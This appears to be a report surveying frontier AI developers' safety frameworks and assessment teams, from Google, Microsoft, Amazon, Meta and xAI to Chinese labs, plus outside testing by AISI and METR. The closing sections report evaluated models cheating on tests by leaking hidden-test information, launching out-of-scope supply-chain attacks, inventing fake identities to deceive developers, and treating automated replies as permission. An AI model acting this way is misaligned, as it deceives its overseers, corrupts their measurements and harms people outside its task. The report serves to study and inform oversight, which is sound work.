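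In *Gemini 3*, thezvi called the framework report that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 very frustrating because it withheld key information or made it hard to follow. He welcomed the length of the Argon report but still often could not tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, always in a way that made Argon look better. He worried more broadly about "holistic" assessment, in which staff run many tests and then form an overall view. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considered the actual decisions at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable so far.

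### Carbon and Neon

Argon was Google's leading model for only a few weeks. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, again to a subset of cyber defenders first. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Carbon's general release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, and announced Neon on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

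Google described each of these models' protections in relation to the previous model's. Carbon builds on Argon's safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), and The Free Press Journal reports that Neon keeps Carbon's level of protection against severe misuse. Google also reported that when its own teams used Carbon for coding, alerts about serious conduct that went against instructions fell by almost 80% compared with Argon.

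Carbon is a good test of the rule on when a new version needs a full assessment. With its guardrails off, it found 88.2% of the flaws in SEC-bench Pro, a test on real software, and scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can work out if a flaw is exploitable. Google says Carbon is better than its predecessors at both tasks. Google already could not rule out that Argon was approaching the cyber CCL, so even a modest gain might put Carbon over it. That seems to meet both conditions for a new assessment, but the second depends on what Google's staff believe about their earlier argument. With a new model every couple of weeks, they have to make that judgement often and quickly.

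## Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI each have a safety framework, but none has an assessment unit as well known as OpenAI's Preparedness team. Microsoft relies on the executives and staff who already run its responsible-AI programme. Amazon has a testing team that reports to senior leaders. Meta has given the job to a director under its Chief AI Officer, and xAI to unnamed "risk owners". At all four, the company's commitments are easier to find out about than the work its staff have done.

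### Microsoft

Microsoft had a review body for frontier models well before OpenAI announced the Preparedness team. In an October 2023 statement, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI. The two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment.

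Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that can do expert work without supervision. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft is still researching how to test for these two and has not yet set thresholds at which a model would fail.

Microsoft's process begins with general tests of reasoning, coding and tool use, because the company regards these abilities as precursors to dangerous ones. Staff screen each frontier model several times during training, again before launch, and at least every six months. They use only tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every new model passes doesn't reveal which is most capable. The screening could miss a model that is unusually good at biology but unremarkable at everything else. Microsoft intends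 to screen for the dangerous abilities themselves once better tests exist.

A model that shows frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment, with elicitation scaled to the resources of real attackers. Evaluators then grade it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. If Microsoft had built Heron, the invented model from the opening section, evaluators would grade it high if it gave meaningful help to someone with a technical education who wanted to make a known weapon. Microsoft would then have to add safeguards and reassess the model until the grade fell to medium or low.

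The framework also covers other companies' models, but only if Microsoft fine-tunes them using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few adaptations of a large model use nearly that much. So when Microsoft builds a product on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is probably the one that assesses catastrophic risk, though Microsoft's general responsible-AI rules still apply.

The "Executive Officers" in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to launch a model. They receive the assessment with a written recommendation, which must include an argument that the risk is medium or lower and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out everything the model could do. This duty is useful because weak elicitation is the easiest way to get a reassuring result.

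Microsoft doesn't identify these officers. The only title its framework gives is Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to the framework. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* identifies Natasha Crampton as that officer. She may well be one of the officers who approve launches, but the framework doesn't establish that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies, gave Microsoft 25% on whether it has a dedicated risk officer, because the company mentioned a similar role without describing it. Anthropic got 75% and most of the others got 0%.

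The framework is just as vague about the testers. Microsoft has a long-standing AI Red Team, whose staff attack its systems to find weaknesses, but the framework calls for red-teaming without assigning it to that team. It does require that "internal experts who are independent from the model development team" decide when to bring in outside testers. This independence requirement is good, but it doesn't cover the people who run the tests or write the recommendation. The whole process is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Seven of the twelve companies in the 2025 scoring got zero for internal audit.

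Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, until its safeguards are adequate. After Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, this is one of the stricter commitments still in force, at least as written.

Much less information is available about practice. Microsoft promises to publish information about each model's evaluations and risk classification. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists a new programme on risks from frontier capabilities and partnerships with government institutes on evaluation, both from 2025–26. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a team that gave colleagues early guidance on novel risks. So people at Microsoft are doing this kind of work, but outsiders can't check a list of programmes the way they can check OpenAI's finding on Astra.

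### Amazon

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which followed from the company's endorsement of the Seoul commitments, centers on a promise not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds Amazon's risk thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Amazon's testing team must report any result above a threshold to senior leaders, including the senior vice president over the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the safeguards before they decide whether to launch. The senior vice president has the strongest reason to want a launch, so a bad result is harder to hide when the security officer and counsel, whose priorities differ, also receive it.

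Amazon has applied the framework to Nova Premier. Its staff tested the model in all three areas and concluded that it was safe to release. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers published on an OECD website, Amazon says it assesses its Nova models at their "maximal capability", its term for testing with elicitation.

An outside firm, Alice, also tested Nova Premier before its launch. According to Alice's own marketing, its experts wrote hostile prompts by hand across all eight of Amazon's responsible-AI categories, which include fairness and privacy, and compared the model with its rivals. These tests mostly covered everyday misuse and bias. A model could do well on them and still be able to help a novice through a virology procedure, so the evidence on catastrophic risk comes mainly from Amazon's own staff.

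### Meta

Meta has come closest of the four to building a unit like OpenAI's. Its original Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced a replacement framework and a safety report on Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

Meta's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the risks it covers. Meta concentrates on the failures that would have to come before a disaster, rather than trying to list every disaster an uncontrolled model might cause. Examples include a model that behaves well in tests but differently in use, or one that disables the systems monitoring it. Focusing on these earlier failures seems a sensible way to make a speculative danger testable.

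The new version sounds softer in one respect. In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a "critical" model and would not release a "high" one. The responses are now "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations", respectively. The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old framework also let Meta go ahead once it had reduced the risk to moderate. A more worrying qualification is that Meta promises to protect the weights of a critical model from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

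The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and prepares the public reports. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work. Together they assign a model's risk level before safeguards.

Meta is less clear about who approves a launch. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the director can approve a model, ask for more testing or require better safeguards. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the second passage governs, the director can hold up a launch only while the Chief AI Officer agrees. Neither passage covers a disagreement between the director and the Chief AI Officer.

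The director's position is also awkward because the Chief AI Officer, judging by the title, is responsible for building the models. If so, the head of assessment works for the head of development. Meta has a separate internal governance function that periodically reviews how product teams manage risk, and the board oversees compliance. These checks apply to the general process, so they may not catch a doubtful finding on one model before it launches. Meta is still developing a protocol for staff to report breaches confidentially. The reports will go to the governance function as well as to the two officers, which is an improvement on Anthropic's earlier arrangement.

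Meta also has rules for trial releases, which address the problem behind Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had defended the delay by calling the release experimental. Before Meta tests a more capable model on a limited share of its users, staff must do a preliminary assessment and add safeguards if they find materially higher risk. The full report must then cover what happened during the trial.

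Meta has published several findings under this framework. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within the Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents and reasons for longer, and found that it stayed at the same risk levels.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, found that the next model reached "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model. This is how the framework is meant to work, and Meta's willingness to report the higher initial rating is some evidence that it was not only trying to look safe.

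The report lists as its authors the preparedness, red-teaming and alignment staff of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the Muse models, and Meta's AI Security team. So Meta does have preparedness staff, though few outsiders have heard of them, and they work inside the lab whose models they assess. They don't rely only on their own tests. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes how the lab's scientists ran PropensityBench, a test developed by researchers at the university and Scale AI, on Muse Spark before its release. Using an outside test gives Meta less opportunity to make the test easy, but Meta's own staff still ran it.

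In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so it helped his argument to present the delay as proof that companies can restrain themselves. If his account is accurate, it is valuable evidence that someone at Meta can hold a model back, which reports on released models can't show. It is unclear whether the director or the Chief AI Officer delayed Muse under the framework or Zuckerberg made the decision himself.

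### xAI

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The finished version from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, about three months late.

In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July that the model had come out with no system card, although xAI claimed to have tested it internally. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, more than a month after the launch. Google had taken about three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI has since published cards more regularly, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons.

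In its next framework, dated 30 December, xAI (2025) set numerical conditions for deployment, which the larger companies mostly avoid. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The second limit is very generous, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, but outsiders can check a numerical limit.

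xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, allows that check for one of the two limits. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases on MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4, so both models were within the rule. For the restricted questions, xAI gave no score on the internal test. It reported only that its filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

The filter matters because Grok 4.20 scored 54% on a test of practical virology, against a human baseline of 22%, and matched the human score on questions about failed laboratory procedures. xAI wrote that the model did worse than people on genetic cloning problems, but the card's table gives 67% for the model and 60% for people. The mistake understates the model's ability in one of the areas that matter most. A critical reader with no stake in the launch, like the stress-testers at Anthropic, would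 probably have caught it.

xAI's overall finding takes up one sentence. With safeguards, it considered Grok 4.20 "to not pose significantly more risk than prior generations of models". This has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, and xAI gives far less of the reasoning. The public could already use Grok 4.20 in xAI's apps when the company wrote the card. Outside testers had received an early version, but the card doesn't identify them or report what they found.

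xAI (2026) rewrote the framework again with effect from 30 June, and both numerical limits disappeared. The company now promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are "acceptable". Read literally, that is stricter than the December text, which allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk identified by a test. But xAI decides what counts as acceptable, and without the numbers nobody outside can tell when it has broken the promise.

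The "risk owners" are xAI's nearest equivalent to a responsible officer. Under the December version, they were to reduce the risks assigned to them, watch for serious incidents and periodically audit whether staff followed the framework, which meant auditing their own work. The June version drops the audits and keeps the other duties. xAI has never named the risk owners in these documents or said how many there are. The June framework also doesn't specify who makes the launch decision. Its two-sentence governance section mentions legal and compliance reviews but no post, committee or team.

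xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, has changed its model cards too. It said the main purpose of its July card for Grok 4.5 was to detail what the model can do, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, has the same stated purpose. The August card has about twenty pages on coding, office work and engineering, followed by roughly ten on safety. Many of the coding and office results come from outside firms that xAI names, so it evidently has no general objection to naming its testers. Five days after publishing the card, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and MASK.

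Press reports on xAI's staffing give a worse picture of its safety work than the company's own documents do. HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*, citing The Washington Post, reported that the safety team had only a few people when xAI was loosening its filters on sexual content. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes an anonymous former employee who told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The complaints were largely about sexual images and loosened restrictions, and the cards show that somebody was testing for weapons risks. xAI also says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it is hiring safety researchers. Still, a team of a few people would struggle to test a frontier model thoroughly and also argue with those who want to release it.

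### If the testers object

Suppose that testers at each company conclude that Heron is too dangerous to release, and the people who built it disagree.

At Microsoft, the testers' case would go to executives responsible for AI governance, who must satisfy themselves that the testing was honest. This looks like the most favourable audience of the four, although Microsoft doesn't identify the executives, so one of them could also be responsible for a product. At Amazon, the head of the developers would hear the case alongside the security chief and a lawyer. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk would have to persuade their own boss, the Chief AI Officer. At xAI, it is unclear whether the risk owners could stop the launch or only object to it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) observes that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack clear decision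 authority, and xAI's is a plain example.

Meta identifies who is accountable more clearly than Microsoft does, but Microsoft probably keeps that person more separate from the developers. This separation matters more before a launch, because a director who depends on the Chief AI Officer for staff and computing power has a reason to interpret a close result in favor of launching. After a launch, it is more useful to know which post was responsible and to have published findings. Meta has given outsiders more of this information to question than xAI has, although both companies leave the assessment largely to their own staff.

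## Chinese AI developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses outside China) had published no safety framework by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index. None of the three has a public rule on who tests a model, which results count or who can stop a launch. Most of what outsiders know comes from one survey, press reports and third-party tests. The clearest sign of assessment work at a Chinese developer came in August 2026, when Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because it was so good at hacking.

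### Promises in Seoul and at home

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in January 2025 that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company among the Seoul signatories. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, more than a year after the deadline for publishing a framework, Zhipu answered that it had no official one yet. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which refers to more than one Chinese signatory, concluded that none of them had fulfilled the commitments, though it also called compliance patchy worldwide. Other Chinese companies may have been willing to sign, as the Carnegie Endowment reported that the commitments' drafters approached them before the summit.

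In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank, announced a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies endorsed them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety and publishes much of the English-language material on AI safety in China.

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent are among the signatories to the China AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. In AGORA's summary, which a second editor had yet to check, the commitments encourage companies to set up AI safety and risk management teams and to test their models rigorously. They also cover data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research.

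The pledge goes further on staffing than the Seoul commitments, which did not include setting up a team. However, AGORA's summary mentions no capability thresholds or promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company could keep the pledge with a team that never considers biological weapons. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a team with that word in its name may spend its time on data leaks or banned content.

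CAICT's commitments were raised again in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers considered DeepSeek's absence from this second round significant. But by another account, the second round was only a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first. If that account is correct, DeepSeek's absence is not significant.

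### The Shanghai framework and its tests

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese equivalent to the missing company policies. It sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines that give early warning, much as Google's alert thresholds do.

The two lines divide models into three zones, described in a later companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A developer can deploy a green-zone model with standard measures. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and authorisation. A red-zone model requires extraordinary steps, such as restricting development or deployment.

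Assessors consider together where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. A hypothetical model, Heron, could therefore pose less risk if only vetted laboratories had access to it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first results the same month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested recent frontier models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
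- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) covered five areas and added 17 harder scenarios to the laboratory's cyber test.

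These results are evidence about models, not determinations by the companies that made them. A green result from Shanghai AI Laboratory did not authorize a company to launch a model, nor did a yellow one require it to add safeguards. The results also don't show whether a model's maker had run similar tests. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices on its frontier-risk monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This is a good reason for developers to have assessment units, but it isn't evidence that they do.

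### Z.ai and the delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. It claimed to have every emergency measure on the survey's list, including a live drill in the past year, a named incident commander and the ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. That last ability is less useful at Z.ai than at OpenAI, because Z.ai publishes the weights of its models and cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

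The survey also asked about task-specific fine-tuning, in which testers elicit a model's capabilities by training it further on a dangerous task. Z.ai reported doing this only for deceptive alignment and autonomy, not for cyberattacks or biology. This is a serious gap for a company that releases weights, because an attacker can do the same training. OpenAI did no such testing for GPT-5.5, whose weights it does not release, but it did test its open-weight model this way for both biology and cyberattacks.

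The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Z.ai's next model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

On 14 August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was highly capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. It had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason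 for delaying open weights before.

Someone at Z.ai could therefore delay a release, at least briefly. It is unclear who had that authority, or what test result would have extended the delay beyond two weeks. The Future of Life Institute had found no clear governance structure at the company two months earlier.

The delay was also much weaker than the limits that OpenAI put on Astra. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits. After the two weeks, Z.ai released the weights under a permissive licence. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) says that Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and reported that fairly simple techniques got past its safeguards. Anthropic is a competitor that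 keeps its own weights closed, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Tse and colleagues review research that supports it and note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training.

The delay probably helped mainly by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside its announcement, but two weeks is a short time to fix that many.

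### Rules for models that cannot be recalled

In November 2026, three Z.ai staff and five people from Concordia AI gave a more developed account of the problem in the open-weight framework. The framework keeps the Shanghai red and yellow lines but changes how a developer should measure a model against them. If Heron's developer planned to publish the model's weights, assessors would have to judge how capable a well-resourced group could make Heron by fine-tuning it. Heron would therefore cross a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed model would.

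The zones also change for open releases. A model gets a full open release only if it is green and stays green after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, perhaps with access for vetted researchers while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A red model stays unreleased pending another evaluation.

The framework adds society's resilience as a fourth consideration. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three exceeds what "the receiving society" can absorb. This test makes sense for a product launched in one country, but it is hard to apply to weights that anyone can download, because they reach well-prepared and poorly prepared countries at the same time.

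Tse and colleagues treat the developer's internal governance as the foundation. They cite proposals for open-source governance committees, security assessments before release and emergency plans. But their document makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to following them. They use the GLM-5.3 release as a practical example of staging, which is a fair description, though three of them work for Z.ai.

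### DeepSeek

An unnamed person told the South China Morning Post in 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated the frontier risks of its models, in particular their ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. The claim rests on that one source, and DeepSeek didn't publish the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, add that the scope and timing of the evaluation are unknown and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed.

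DeepSeek published some safety testing in September 2025 with its *Nature* paper on R1, its reasoning model. According to tech360.tv, the testing included red-team tests, based on an Anthropic framework, that try to get a model to produce harmful speech. Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, said the paper gave more "granular" details of DeepSeek's testing than before. Citing the paper, Tse and colleagues warn that a jailbroken model's answers are easier to misuse in practice if the model reasons well, and that further fine-tuning can weaken its protections.

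The paper is much better evidence than the anonymous report, because DeepSeek put its name to it and reviewers examined it. But it concerns whether a model can be made to produce harmful speech, which is a more ordinary risk than a model copying itself to another server.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot

According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba has one team working on the safety of its Qwen models and another on security for the company. The institute also says Alibaba has disclosed more than its Chinese peers about whether its models tend towards misalignment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes an Alibaba report on alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening. The institute still gave Alibaba a failing grade for risk assessment, as it did DeepSeek and Z.ai.

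ByteDance has formed a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department grew out of a data team, and the duties TechNode lists are mostly sourcing, generating and cleaning training data. They also include evaluating quality, which is quite different from testing for catastrophic risk.

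There is even less evidence about Moonshot. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi now has a safeguard that limits its use for cyberattacks, but this doesn't show who assessed the danger or how.

### What the state asks these staff to do

Chinese law also creates much other work for safety staff. The national requirements summarised by the Future of Life Institute include filing algorithms with the authorities, assessing security before deployment, labelling AI-generated content, logging the sources of training data and making models refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and, in criminal cases, prison. A recommended national standard sets out the method for the security assessment, and companies treat it as nearly compulsory because regulators use it to judge compliance.

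No binding Chinese national rule explicitly addressed frontier risks as of June 2026. A draft Shanghai standard lists dangerous abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, but its more specific testing requirement concerns cyberattacks. The revised Cybersecurity Law supports better monitoring of AI risks but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

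Companies respond quickly to binding rules. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance took AI agent features offline in the summer of 2026 because of new regulations on human-like AI services. A manager with a limited safety budget would reasonably spend it on complying with such rules first.

CAICT's evaluations also take up testers' time. Companies can register to have their models assessed for safety and security and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Such tests can overlap with frontier-risk assessment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. But the same think tank ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low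 priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

Official attention may be shifting. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. That month the standards body TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The regulator has preferred annual updates to this framework over new binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is therefore a useful guide to what staff may have to do later.

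### Little work or unpublished work

The companies' silence may mean that they do little of this work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that regulators remain focused on information security and content. Several people the Asia Society spoke to argued that American limits on computing power leave labs with fewer resources for testing. That is plausible, but the argument also suits people who want the limits lifted.

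Alternatively, the companies may do this work but keep it private. Chang and Hsiao report that experts think Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. The anonymous report about DeepSeek is consistent with this, as is Z.ai's survey answer. Z.ai said it has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI safe but hasn't published it because the field is developing rapidly and much remains uncertain.

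Both explanations are probably partly true, but Z.ai's survey answers favour the first. The company readily claimed credit for its emergency planning, so it had little reason to understate its testing, yet it reported fine-tuning tests in only one area. It may have tested for other dangers by other methods. Still, Z.ai was the most forthcoming of the Chinese developers, and the programme it described was much smaller than those at OpenAI or Anthropic. It is unlikely that the less forthcoming companies were all doing far more.

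Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* points to the documents that Z.ai and another developer, MiniMax, disclosed for their share listings as a new source on how such companies present their safety work. They may be better evidence than survey answers because investors can hold a company to its listing documents.

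## Testing in-house and testing by outsiders

Assessment units run most tests on a new model themselves and give selected parts of the work to outsiders: government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-profits such as METR, and specialist companies. Outside testers made some of the most worrying public findings of 2026, but it is hard to identify a launch decision that any of them changed.

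### What stays in-house and what goes out

In-house staff can test a model throughout its training, retrain it on a dangerous task to see how much it improves, and look up how it behaved when colleagues used it. Outsiders usually get one nearly finished version for a limited time, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. The unit therefore does most of the repeated, routine testing.

Companies use outside evaluators mainly for their expertise. Third-party evaluators have specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of cyber tests, ranging from small, well-defined tasks to attacks on current off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws. A security company can keep such tests up to date more easily than a unit that also has to cover biology and AI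 research.

A government institute can also compare rival companies' models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can measure each new model against earlier ones. OpenAI's staff can't test an unreleased Claude model with its safeguards switched off, because Anthropic wouldn't give them one.

The computing for such tests costs little, but building a test can take months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that a typical run cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration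 mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, AISI now needs a harder test to tell the best models apart.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI had released the model two weeks before AISI published its results.

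### Three tests and what they changed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested whether it could carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that people would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

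AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside.

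The result was also soon out of date. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the earlier version had failed.

There is no public sign that the April result changed Anthropic's plans. AISI had early access, so Anthropic may have heard the results before announcing the model, but AISI published them afterwards. The results were more useful to outsiders, who could check Anthropic's claims against a test by an organisation with no stake in the model.

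METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need. OpenAI gave METR both the final version and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions), along with access to the model's unedited reasoning.

In June, METR (2026) reported that it could not produce a robust estimate because Sol cheated so often. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score it.

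| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR still said it did not believe that Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which gave OpenAI no reason to change its plans. It based this view on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is sensible, but less independent than a reader might expect from an outside evaluation.

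METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood that the staff were checking for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But it pointed out that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

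AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra was supposed to carry out a security test within set limits. In 29.2% of runs, it instead completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside those limits, tampering with software that other people rely on. Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

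Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and changed its behaviour.

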